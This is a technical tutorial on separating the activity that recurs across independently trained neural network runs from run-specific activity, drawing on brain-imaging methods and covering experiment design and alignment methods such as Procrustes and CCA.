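# Separating input-driven from run-specific activity in trained neural networks

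## What input-driven and run-specific activity mean

An artificial neural network starts training from random weights and usually receives the training examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Two copies of a network that differ only in their seeds typically perform about equally well, but their internal activity differs. When both receive the same photograph, some of the activity in their internal units matches and some appears in only one copy. Researchers compare many copies to separate the activity that would recur if the network were trained again from the activity specific to one copy. Much of the reasoning comes from brain imaging, where neuroscientists faced the same problem when studying people who watched the same film.

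A run is one training of a network, from random initialization to final weights. Unless stated otherwise, compared runs share a recipe (architecture, data, objective) and differ in random seed. The shared component is the part of the response to the inputs that recurs across runs. The run-specific component is the part that the trained network from one run reliably repeats for the same input but networks from the other runs lack. Within-run noise is the part that changes when the same trained network receives the same input again.

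### Hidden activity as a table

A neural network has hidden layers between its input and output, and the neurons in each layer compute numbers from the layer before. To study one layer, researchers feed the network a fixed list of inputs and record every neuron's value for each one. This gives a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made such a table for each of 162 vision models, all from the same 22,248 photographs of objects. Row 500 is the same photograph in every table, but the columns don't correspond across tables, because neuron 12 in one training run has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another, even if both used the same training recipe.

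Different tables of activity can produce the same output. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, and their values for some input are 3 and 1. The output neuron weights them by 2 and 1 and computes 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. In another run, the two neurons may be swapped, with values 1 and 3 and output weights 1 and 2, and the output is again 7. A run could also mix the neurons. If its first neuron holds the sum of the original pair and its second is unchanged, the values are 4 and 1, and output weights of 2 and −1 give 2×4 − 1×1 = 7. The outputs match for every input because 2(h₁ + h₂) − h₂ = 2h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the original neurons' values.

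*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives the general rule for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Multiplying the hidden layer by any invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Features of the input that the task does not need can also enter the hidden layer in nearly any arrangement, as long as the output weights cancel them. The researchers demonstrated this with a network that solved its task perfectly while its hidden activity formed the shape of an elephant. In nonlinear networks, the exact cancellation fails for most mixtures of hidden neurons, though it still holds when the neurons are only reordered. Simulations of nonlinear networks supported the main findings.

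Some solutions allow much less variation in hidden activity than others. Braun and colleagues prove that among networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights, the hidden activity can differ only by a rotation or reflection. These networks therefore all have the same similarity matrix, a table of how similar a network's responses are for every pair of inputs, because rotating the activity or reordering the neurons does not change the matrix. Since the possible variation depends on the solution, researchers have to measure whether two runs with equal outputs also have similar hidden activity.

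In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. Accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%. For each network, the researchers computed a matrix of distances between its responses to 1,000 test images, then measured how much variance the matrices of two networks shared. The matrices were very similar in the first layer but shared only 44% of their variance by the deepest layers. In a second architecture the figure fell only to 71%, so the size of the drop depends on the architecture. Most of the differences were within categories. When the researchers averaged the responses within each category and compared only the ten averages, the final layers shared 88% of their variance. For example, the networks placed cats relative to trucks in much the same way,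 but differed more in which cat images they represented as similar.

More recently, Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, varied the training history instead of the seed. Pairs of small digit classifiers started from identical weights, learned two sets of digits in opposite orders, and then trained on the same final data. In sixteen of twenty pairs, the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points, but their hidden layers still differed measurably. In a separate set of five pairs, the difference remained after 50,000 updates on the common data. The matched networks also gave different answers on about 3% of test images, so some of the internal difference does affect the output. In this literature, "similar outputs" nearly always means similar scores.

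### The model from film viewing

Brain imaging supplies the standard way of writing such activity down. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, consider people who lie in a scanner and follow the same film or story. For person A, the signal at time t in one voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, is

x_A(t) = a_A c(t) + b_A id_A(t) + e_A(t)

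Here c(t) is the response that the stimulus evokes consistently in everyone, so it has no subscript for the person. The term id_A(t) is A's own response to the stimulus. For example, a scene may remind A of a private memory, or A may feel the same emotion later than other viewers do. The last term, e_A(t), is unrelated to the stimulus and covers spontaneous thought (a grocery list, in the tutorial's example), breathing, head motion and scanner noise. The weights a_A and b_A set how strongly the two stimulus-driven responses appear. The model is still commonly used, and *Bayesian Sparsity Modeling of Shared Neural Response* (2026) presents it as the largely accepted account.

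We can correlate A's signal with that of a second person, B, over the length of the film. Multiplying the two sums gives nine products. Eight of them pair components that have no systematic relation, such as A's memories with B's or A's head motion with the film, so they average out over time. This leaves the product of c with itself, which averages to a_A × a_B when all components are scaled to unit variance. This intersubject correlation therefore isolates c without a prior description of what c looks like. Averaging the signals of many people estimates c itself, because the components specific to each person cancel.

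However, the measure cannot detect id. A correlation near zero may mean that the region does not respond to the film, or that it responds strongly but differently in each person. *Idiosynchrony* (Finn, Glerean and colleagues, 2020) notes that id and e cannot be told apart from one viewing per person. They can be separated by showing A the film twice and correlating A's two responses. The common response, c, and A's own response, id, both recur on the second viewing, while the noise, e, is new, so the within-person correlation reflects c and id together. If it is higher than the between-person correlation, the difference is evidence of id.

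In *Reliable Individual Differences in Brain Responses during Naturalistic Movie Viewing*, Ma, Huckins and colleagues (2024) used this design with a hundred people, who watched half an hour of the film *Whiplash* twice, about a year apart. In the best 90 data sets, within-person correlation exceeded between-person correlation throughout the cortex. The researchers also split the variance into shared, idiosyncratic and noise portions. The idiosyncratic portion was larger than the shared one over much of the cortex, especially in prefrontal regions, and the shared portion dominated only in visual and auditory cortex. Christiano and Michelmann (2026), in *Reliability and signal comparison of OPM-MEG, fMRI & iEEG*, found a similar pattern in eleven people who saw a film clip twice, with a peak correlation of 0.35 within people and 0.15 between them.

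These personal responses also carry information. Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, compared 43 viewers of four films and found two patterns that noise would not produce. Pairs of people with similar brain responses to one half of the films tended to have similar responses to the other half, and this similarity also predicted how similarly people described the films afterwards.

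Still, repeat viewing is an imperfect measure, because people habituate and experience a second viewing differently from the first. If the timing of a private reaction shifts between viewings, the reaction will look like noise. Christiano and Michelmann note the opposite problem, that noise peculiar to one person can recur across viewings and inflate the within-person figure. Ma and colleagues matched brains by anatomy alone, so when two people represent the same thing in slightly different places, their activity counts as idiosyncratic.

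### What changes when the viewer is a network

The same model applies to neural networks if runs replace people and a list of inputs replaces the moments of the film. Intersubject correlation becomes cross-run correlation, which is the correlation, over a common set of inputs, between corresponding activity in two runs. Finding corresponding activity usually takes an alignment, a fitted map that puts the activity of different runs into common coordinates. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) borrowed an alignment model directly from brain imaging that treats each network's activity as a rotated copy of one common pattern. For ten small image classifiers, it accounted for about 90% of the variance in the last hidden layer and less in earlier layers. Mehrer and colleagues saw agreement fall with depth, so depth alone does not predict how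 much runs share. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) applies the same logic to language models, with ten runs for each of three training objectives and similarity matrices correlated over all 45 pairs of runs.

In a deterministic feedforward network, however, e is zero. Such a network passes numbers from input to output once, with no loops and no memory, so the same input always gives exactly the same activity. Every number in its hidden layers is a consequence of the input and the trained weights. The run-specific component is therefore a response to the input just as much as the shared component is.

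For example, a neuron might compute a weighted sum of two input features, u and v. The weight on u is 1 in every run, but the weight on v depends on the seed and is +1 in half of all runs and −1 in the rest. In run A the neuron computes u + v, and in run B it computes u − v. The v terms cancel when averaged over many runs, so the shared component is u.

| Input (u, v) | Run A | Run B | Shared component | Run-specific in A | Run-specific in B |
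|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| (2, 1), second showing | 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 5 | −1 | 2 | +3 | −3 |

For the input (2, 1), run A responds with 3, of which 2 is shared with the other run and 1 is specific to run A. Showing run A the same input again produces the same response. The run-specific part disappears when v is removed from the input and triples when v is tripled. The input therefore causes both parts, so it would be wrong to contrast them as "input-driven" and "idiosyncratic". The comparison here separates shared from unshared responses to the input.

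Suppose the network has added noise, and run A responds to two showings of (2, 1) with 3.4 and 2.8. If its average over many showings is 3, the deviations of +0.4 and −0.2 are activity that the input did not cause. The distinction between "input-driven" and "idiosyncratic" separates activity by cause only in noisy networks like this one, or in networks that generate activity of their own, as some recurrent networks do. Even in these networks, the run-specific +1 is input-driven.

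A low correlation between two brains is ambiguous, because the region may not respond to the film at all. A deterministic feedforward network has no noise, so a neuron whose activity varies across inputs is responding to them, even if its activity doesn't match that of neurons in other runs. Repeating the inputs produces identical activity, so the within-run correlation is exactly 1, one showing is enough, and habituation does not arise. Poor alignment between runs can still make shared activity look run-specific, much as anatomical matching does in the film studies.

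The film model's assumption that one person's own response is unrelated to another's holds on average over people, but not for each pair. In the toy neuron, suppose u and v vary independently between +1 and −1 over the inputs. Runs A and B, which have opposite weights on v, then correlate at 0, although half of the variance in each is shared. Two runs with the same weight on v correlate at 1. Averaging over many pairs gives 0.5, the correct shared fraction.

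### Noise in real networks

Exact determinism is an idealisation, at least for large language models. Computers round when they add, so the total depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, and that order can depend on how many requests the machine processes together. *DiFR* (2025) explains that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts, the route can also depend on the other requests in the batch. This variation is noise with respect to the input under study.

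Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size affects activity in two 8-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, with the weights and prompt held fixed. In 32-bit arithmetic, at least 99.9% of the activity vectors at the end of the prompt were identical to the last bit. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, the typical change was about 1%. That is small compared with the differences between seeds that Mehrer's group reported, although the two measures are not on the same scale. Rounding is a bigger problem when the model generates text, because it occasionally changes a word and the altered text becomes part of the model's input. After 20 generated tokens (words or pieces of words), the two runs were on different tokens in a quarter of the bfloat16 comparisons. Once the texts differ, any comparison of activity mixes noise with the effect of a changed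 input. Feeding every run the same fixed text avoids this.

Researchers sometimes add noise deliberately, as with dropout, which silences random neurons. Dropout normally operates only during training, but researchers can leave it on afterwards and average over repeated passes. Mehrer and colleagues tried dropout both in training and at test time. It could raise the agreement between their networks, but substantial differences remained, as one would expect if they are run-specific responses rather than noise.

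### Shared, learned and used

Training did not necessarily produce the component that runs share. Copies of one architecture already have much in common before training. In *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), two untrained vision networks with different seeds agreed on most of each image's nearest neighbours, with a mean overlap of 0.83. The inputs contribute too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that the internal structure of trained networks mainly reflects the structure of the data. If so, a pattern may recur in every run because it is prominent in the photographs.

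A network may not use the activity that its runs share. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, a feature that is irrelevant to the task can enter the hidden layer and then be cancelled by the output weights. If this happened in every run, the feature would be perfectly shared but contribute nothing to any answer. Run-specific activity is also more than a residue. Across the 162 vision models of Mahner and colleagues, which differ in much more than their seeds, the dimensions peculiar to one model accounted for as much of that model's similarity structure as the dimensions that recurred in many, even though human raters could make no sense of 78% of the least shared ones. Because a correlation can't establish whether a network's answers depend on either component, testing this requires changing the activity and observing the output.

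## Choosing which runs and inputs to compare

Whether activity counts as shared depends on which runs a researcher compares. Suppose two runs start from different weights but receive the training images in the same order. If that order affects hidden activity, the effect appears in both runs, and the analysis will misclassify it as input-driven.

This error can be large. In the toy neuron from the previous section, which computes u + v or u − v depending on the run, half of the variance is shared across runs. If the order of the training data determines the sign of v and every run uses the same order, then every run computes u + v, the cross-run correlation is 1, and the whole response looks shared. If the initial weights determine the sign instead, fixing the order does not cause this error.

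A run's activity for input x is a function f(x; w, o, a, F), where w is the initial weights, o is the data order, a is the other random choices in training, and F is everything fixed. The shared component is the average of f over w, o and a. If all runs use one order o*, the average becomes the shared component plus g(x, o*), the mean effect of that order over all initial weights. Adding more runs with the same order does not remove g.

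### What varies and what stays fixed

The seed sets the initial weights and the data order, and usually the augmentation, meaning random changes to training examples such as flipping an image. Some recipes also inject noise at every training step. Hardware rounding also adds a little variation.

The term "data order" can cover more than the order of the texts. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with many seeds, using software that shuffles documents and then packs them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens. A new seed therefore changes which texts share a sequence as well as when each text appears in training.

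Runs that differ only in seed share a data set and an architecture, so what they have in common may depend on either one. If every train in the training photographs stands on rails, every run may learn to treat rails as part of a train, and comparing seeds will not reveal that the photograph collection is the cause. Detecting this requires runs trained on separately collected data.

### How much each source contributes

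Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured each source of variation between runs separately, using small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The training code had separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. With all three fixed, training gave the same network every time. Jordan then varied one seed at a time, with 4,000 runs per condition.

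After one epoch (one pass through the training set), varying a single source of variation produced 25–40% less variance in test accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, the difference had vanished. The standard deviation was 0.158% when only the initial weights varied and 0.160% when all three sources did.

After long training, a tiny change to one weight can make two networks differ almost as much as changing every seed. Jordan multiplied one weight by 1.001 at the start of training and kept all the seeds the same. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. In short training, the corresponding figures were 7.0–7.5% and about 8.5%. Long training amplifies any early difference, so the variation in this setting can't be clearly attributed to one source. Differences in training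 length may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether initial weights or data order matters more.

Image generators show a related pattern. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained many copies of a generator called SiT and scored each by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. SiT's training has a third major source of randomness, the noise that the training loss adds at every step.

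| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Training noise only | 0.336 |
| Initial weights only | 0.294 |
| Data order only | 0.221 |
| All three | 0.438 |

If the three contributions were independent, their variances would add, and the total would be √(0.336² + 0.294² + 0.221²) ≈ 0.50. The observed total was 0.44. Dufour and colleagues attribute the difference to variance that the sources share through the trained weights.

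When sources of variation interact, the variances measured by varying each source alone can add up to more than the variance measured by varying them all together. Suppose a run's outcome is +1 or −1, the product of a sign set by the initial weights and a sign set by the data order. Varying either source alone gives a variance of 1. Varying both also gives 1, although the separate variances sum to 2. Experiments that vary one source at a time count an interaction once for every source involved, so their results can't be read as shares of the total variance.

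The generator result is weak evidence on its own because the figure of 0.44 comes from 25 runs, and its standard error of about 0.06 is as large as the gap. Jordan's classifiers are much clearer evidence. Three sources that each produce about 0.16% would combine to 0.28% if they were independent, but together they produced 0.16%.

Dufour's group also retrained the generator 24 times with every seed fixed, so that only the hardware could cause differences. The final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047. FID summarises a whole set of images and could miss changes to individual ones, so this small spread does not establish that the networks had the same hidden activity. Same-seed retrains can measure the effect of hardware, but they are poor substitutes for runs with new seeds.

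### Why a shared data order still matters

Jordan found that varying the initial weights alone produces all the variance, which seems to imply that runs may as well share a data order. This is nearly right for average accuracy. The total variance equals the variance among runs with the same order plus the variance between the averages for different orders. If the first term equals the total, the second must be close to zero, though even 4,000 runs could miss an effect of a few percent.

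However, accuracy is a sum over images, so effects on different images can cancel. Suppose every run with one order gets image A right and image B wrong, and every run with another order gets A wrong and B right. Accuracy is the same under both orders, so the variance of accuracy doesn't reflect that the order determines which image a run gets wrong.

The disagreement rates are stronger evidence because they compare predictions image by image. They indicate that a shared data order has at most a small effect on the classes these classifiers predict. But a predicted class summarizes a network's activity only coarsely, and runs that disagree on a label can still share hidden structure. The classifiers were also trained on the same data up to 128 times, with reshuffling, whereas the Pythia language models studied by van der Wal's group were trained on most of their text about once.

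Language models memorise text better when they have seen it recently, so the order of the training data affects the probabilities they assign. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) correlated the probability that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters gave each of its training texts with the text's position in training. The correlation was clear over many texts. A second Pythia model of the same size, trained with an independent order, showed almost no correlation with those positions. Two runs that shared an order would presumably both give higher probabilities to the late texts, and someone comparing the runs would wrongly attribute this to the texts' content.

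In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that training order left a trace in a model's hidden activity. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, with random strings in place of people's names. A linear classifier applied to the hidden activity could distinguish names learned in the first stage from names learned in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names the classifier had not been trained on. After 30 more epochs on all the facts mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

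Changing the data order between runs, in addition to the initial weights, appears to have only a small effect on ordinary predictions. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured "spread", which is how much the loss falls when several runs pool their predictions. Runs that make identical predictions have a spread of zero. In small character-level models, changing both the data order and the initial weights gave a spread only about 4% higher on average than changing the weights alone. They measured this on text outside the training set, where a memory of the training order has less influence on predictions.

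Varying the order of the training data between runs is a sensible default, because it takes no extra compute when training a new run. To measure the effect of order, a researcher can cross it with the initial weights, for example by training every combination of four sets of initial weights and four orders. If pairs of runs that share only an order agree more than pairs that share neither, the order is responsible for the difference. When existing runs already share an order, testing them on text from outside the training set reduces the effect of that shared order on the comparison.

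### Runs that share part of their training

Fine-tuning experiments often start every run from the same pretrained model. These runs share initial weights and a long training history, so they have much more in common than runs that share only a data order. Krasheninnikov's group found that the direction in activity that encoded training order was roughly the same in four fine-tuning runs with different data. They suspect that the common starting model already contained this direction.

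Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the cost of a shared history. They trained character-level models along one path and then let copies continue with the remaining data in different orders. If the shared part is a fraction s of training, the fraction of spread lost compared with independent runs is approximately

0.857 × s^0.445

Sharing the first tenth of training reduces the spread between runs by about 31%, and sharing the first half reduces it by about 63%. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the spread a further two to four times. Fine-tuning one pretrained model with several seeds can show what recurs across fine-tuning runs, but a claim about pretraining needs separate pretraining runs.

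### How many runs

Two runs give only one measurement of agreement, which isn't enough to tell whether that level of agreement is typical. Measuring variation around the runs' own mean also underestimates it, because each run contributes to that mean. With S independent runs, the expected variance around their mean is (S − 1)/S of the true variance, which is half for two runs, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten. Multiplying by S/(S − 1) corrects this on average, but the estimate remains uncertain. For roughly normal data, the standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about 50% of its value with three runs, 24% with ten and 14% with 25. Runs that share more than the training recipe provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

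Outliers are another reason to train more runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of their ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. One outlier would affect two of the three pairs in a set of three runs, but only nine of the 45 pairs in a set of ten. Ravanbakhsh's group excluded any Pythia run whose loss was too far above the median for its size. This kind of rule is defensible if the researcher sets it before measuring agreement, but it can make the training recipe look more consistent than it is.

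*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal method that can suggest how many runs represent a training recipe well. The method pools the outputs of many runs into a reference distribution, then finds the fraction of a single run's outputs that must be discounted for that run to fit the reference. Because it compares distributions of outputs without matching them input by input, two runs could pass while giving different answers to most inputs. Ten runs is a reasonable target for small networks, and three is a bare minimum for networks that take a lot of compute to train.

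### Public sets of language models

Few researchers can pretrain ten language models, but several groups have released sets that differ by seed.

| Set | Parameters | Runs | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia with PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 per size | Initial weights and batch composition together |
| PolyPythias, extra runs | 160 million | 3 and 3 | Only data order in three, only initial weights in three |
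| DataDecide | 7 million to 1.28 billion | 3 per size | Seed, with separate series for different training data |
| Marin Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion, eleven sizes | 3 per size | Seed |
| MultiBERTs | One size (BERT-base) | 25 | Seed |
| Mistral GPT-2 | 124 and 355 million | 10 in total | Seed |

PolyPythias is the best starting point for most questions. It has 154 saved checkpoints per run, and its extra runs help separate, at least roughly, the effects of data order from those of initial weights. Delphi includes much larger models, but it has only three runs per size, so one outlier can easily skew the results. Its larger models also trained on more text, so a trend across sizes combines the effects of model size and amount of data.

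Above 10 billion parameters, the models in Ravanbakhsh's inventory differ in more than the seed. One pair consists of two DeepSeek releases that share their early training. Results from small models need adjusting before they apply to larger ones, because runs agree more as models grow. In the four seed-only series that Ravanbakhsh's group fitted, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the spread between runs by 27–37%.

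### Choosing the inputs

Measured agreement depends on both the networks and the test inputs. In the toy neuron, the shared fraction is Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(v)). With the same networks, it is 50% if the two features vary equally over the test inputs and 90% if u has three times the standard deviation of v. A broad set of inputs, covering the range that the networks were trained to handle, is therefore the natural default. However, a broad set can hide weaker agreement within categories. Mehrer's group found that its classifiers agreed much better on categories than on the images within them, so it helps to report agreement within categories as well as over the whole set. Inputs can also make unrelated networks look similar, so agreement should be compared with a measured chance level.

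The inputs used to fit an alignment must be separate from those used to measure agreement. A general linear map uses d adjustable weights to predict each neuron's activity in one run from all d neurons in another. With d or fewer inputs, it can usually fit perfectly even if the two runs have nothing in common. The split should also keep related inputs together. Neighbouring words from one document, for example, are so alike that dividing them between the two sets would make the sets less independent.

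Selecting runs by their scores on the test inputs causes a similar problem. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in two and picked the quarter of fully trained networks that scored best on one half. On the other half, their accuracy was only 0.02 percentage points above average.

For language models, fresh text also avoids passages that every run has memorised. Ravanbakhsh's group used web pages collected in August 2026, after the models they compared had been trained, though such pages can still quote older text.

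A second, shifted set of inputs tests whether runs still agree on unfamiliar material. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy by removing the chance variation due to a finite test set. It was 0.034% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257% on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan also found that a network's accuracy on sketches barely predicted its accuracy on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, so one shifted set cannot replace another. The spread among language models was similarly higher on chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and formal proofs than on web text.

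Both results concern outputs, so hidden activity needs its own test. One approach is to fit the alignment on ordinary inputs and apply it unchanged to the shifted set. If agreement drops, the researcher can refit the alignment on part of the shifted set and test it on the rest. If agreement recovers, the runs still contain matching information, but the original alignment no longer lines it up. If agreement stays low, the runs probably respond differently to the shifted inputs.

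### Designs for common questions

| Question | What to vary | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Which activity would recur if the same recipe were run again? | Initial weights, data order, augmentation and training noise, all together | Architecture, data set, training length and test inputs |
| Does a shared data order create agreement? | Initial weights and data order in every combination | Everything else, then compare pairs that share an order with pairs that share nothing |
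| Does the agreement depend on the particular training examples? | Separate samples from the same source, with several seeds for each | Architecture, amount of data and test inputs |
| Does it depend on the architecture? | Architecture, with several seeds for each | Training data and test inputs |
| How much variation comes from hardware? | Nothing deliberately; repeat the same training | All seeds, software and type of machine |
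| When in training do runs become distinct? | The point at which copies separate | Total training length and recipe |
| Does agreement hold only for familiar inputs? | The test set, using several kinds of shift | The trained networks and, at first, the alignment |

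## Putting the runs into common coordinates

*Convergent Learning* (2015) points out that reordering a layer's neurons gives an equivalent network, so neuron 17 in one run need not correspond to neuron 17 in another. Averaging raw activity across runs therefore removes much of the activity they share. Suppose ten runs all contain the same 512 uncorrelated signals, each with variance 1, in random order. All of the activity is shared, but the average of neuron 17 over the ten runs mixes mostly different signals and has a variance of only about 0.1. A researcher who took this average as the shared component would wrongly conclude that about 90% of the activity is run-specific.

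Before comparing runs, researchers fit a map that aligns one run's activity with another's. These maps differ in how freely they can change the activity to make it match. A strict map can miss activity that the runs share, and a very flexible one can make unrelated runs look similar.

### A rotation between two neurons

Two runs respond to four inputs as follows.

| Input | Run A, neuron 1 | Run A, neuron 2 | Run B, neuron 1 | Run B, neuron 2 |
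|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Neuron 1 in run A is uncorrelated with neuron 1 in run B, and the same is true of neuron 2. However, if we plot each response as a point in a plane, run B's points are run A's points rotated by 90 degrees. Rotating them back makes the two runs match exactly.

Finding the best such turn is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Let X_A be run A's activity with one row per neuron and one column per input, after subtracting each neuron's mean. The problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation or reflection, that minimises

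‖X_A − Q X_B‖²

which is the sum of squared differences over all neurons and inputs. The solution takes three steps:

1. Compute M = X_A X_Bᵀ, which sums the products of activity for every pair of neurons across the two runs.
2. Factor M by singular value decomposition into U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative stretches.
3. Discard the stretches and set Q = U Vᵀ.

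This works because multiplying by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change the total size of the activity, so the Q that minimizes the difference between X_A and Q X_B also maximizes their overlap. The overlap can't exceed the sum of the singular values in Σ, and Q = U Vᵀ reaches that limit.

In the example, M has rows (0, −16) and (4, 0). Removing its stretches, 16 and 4, leaves Q with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The first aligned neuron is then run B's neuron 2 with its sign flipped, and the second is run B's neuron 1. For input 1, the aligned activity is (2, 1), the same as in run A.

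Reordering run B's neurons would not be enough to align the runs here, because swapping them gives correlations of −1 and 1. Allowing sign flips as well would fix this case, but not one where the runs differ by an eighth of a turn. If the two signals have equal variance, each neuron in one run then has a correlation of about 0.71 or −0.71 with each neuron in the other. Any one-to-one matching accounts for only half of the variance, while a rotation accounts for all of it.

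### From strict maps to free ones

A permutation pairs each neuron with exactly one neuron in the other run. Two runs match under a permutation only if they have the same individual neurons, so a response that is spread over several neurons in only one of the runs counts as run-specific. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes a relaxed version, soft matching, for layers of different sizes.

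An orthogonal map treats two runs as the same if the distances and angles between their responses agree. It ignores which neurons carry a signal, but differences in a signal's strength between runs remain after alignment. This is a natural choice for a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, because the model computes nearly the same function if we rotate the stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) compared orthogonal and permutation maps on the weights of separately trained transformers, measuring how much the loss rises along a straight path between two aligned sets of weights. Repeated rounds of orthogonal matching reduced this rise substantially, whereas permutation matching barely improved.

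Procrustes aligns two runs. The shared response model, which Lu and colleagues took from brain imaging, aligns many at once by minimising

Σ_i ‖X_i − W_i S‖², with W_iᵀ W_i = I

The rows of S are k signals common to all runs. Each W_i has k perpendicular columns of length 1 and maps those signals onto run i's neurons. One way to fit the model is to alternate between updating S and updating the W_i. With the W_i fixed, the best S is the average of W_iᵀ X_i over runs, and with S fixed, each W_i is a Procrustes solution. The alternation can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. To check for this, Lu's group multiplied one network's activity by ten random orthogonal matrices, and the model recovered the common signals.

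The researcher has to choose k. If k is too small, weaker shared signals end up in the remainder and look run-specific. If k is too large, S can include signals that occur in only one run. A signal of variance u in all N runs reduces the error by N·u per input, while a signal of variance v in a single run reduces it by only v/N. A single-run signal therefore displaces a shared one only if its variance is more than N² times as large. This threshold is 4 times for two runs and 100 times for ten.

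Generalised Procrustes analysis, a closely related method, rotates every run towards a consensus without discarding dimensions. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) centres each run, scales it to the same total size and pads smaller layers with zeros before rotating it.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of run A's neurons and a weighted sum of run B's that correlate as highly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The canonical correlations are the singular values of M after rescaling each run's activity to have equal variance in every direction. Two runs count as the same if one's activity is an invertible linear function of the other's. A direction with 0.1% of the variance counts as much as a direction with 50%, so agreement on trivial activity can raise the score. Two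 variants are SVCCA, which drops the weakest directions first, and projection-weighted CCA, which weights the pairs unequally.

A general linear map predicts each neuron in run A from all the neurons in run B by least squares. It can amplify signals as well as rotate them, so if a feature dominates run A but has a hundredth of that amplitude in run B, the map can multiply it by 100 and fit run A perfectly. A later layer could do the same, so this is reasonable for finding what information the runs share, but misleading for judging whether they represent it equally strongly. The result also depends on the direction of prediction, because if run B contains everything in run A and more, B predicts A perfectly but A does not fully predict B.

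Nonlinear maps are even more flexible. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that a deep network used as the map can create one run's structure from an unrelated run, in which case the score measures the map's capacity.

| Map | Treats as the same | Can wrongly absorb | Can wrongly leave over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The same neurons in another order | Little, given enough inputs | Signals spread over different neurons |
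| Orthogonal map | The same distances and angles | Differences in which neurons carry a signal | Shared signals of different strength |
| Shared response model | The same k signals, rotated | Strong private signals, if k is large | Weak shared signals, if k is small |
| Canonical correlation | The same information, in any linear form | Differences in strength; agreement on trivial directions | Nonlinear relations |
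| General linear map | Whatever one run can linearly predict in the other | Differences in strength | Nonlinear relations |

Theory gives some guidance on the choice. An earlier result showed that, with unlimited data and perfect training, the last hidden layer of classifiers and GPT-style language models is the same in every run up to a linear map. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result and proves that activity in earlier layers is nearly the same up to a rotation, reflection or shift, provided that the rest of the network barely stretches or compresses distances. The guarantee weakens quickly as distortion increases, because the permitted error grows with √(2L + L²), where L is the largest fractional distortion. For a distortion of 10%, this factor is already 0.46.

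Nelson and colleagues also compared the maps on pairs of trained networks, measuring the average remaining distance between matched responses as a fraction of the activity's overall diameter. For two Pythia-160M language models, this error was 0.219 with a permutation, 0.150 with a rotation plus rescaling, and 0.131 with a general linear map. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the figures were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. Allowing rotation accounted for about four fifths of the improvement. Nelson's group appears to have measured these errors on the same activity used to fit the maps. This favours the more flexible maps, so the true advantage of the general linear map may be even smaller. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a similar result from 2021, in which Procrustes aligned the later layers of convolutional networks as accurately as a general linear map.

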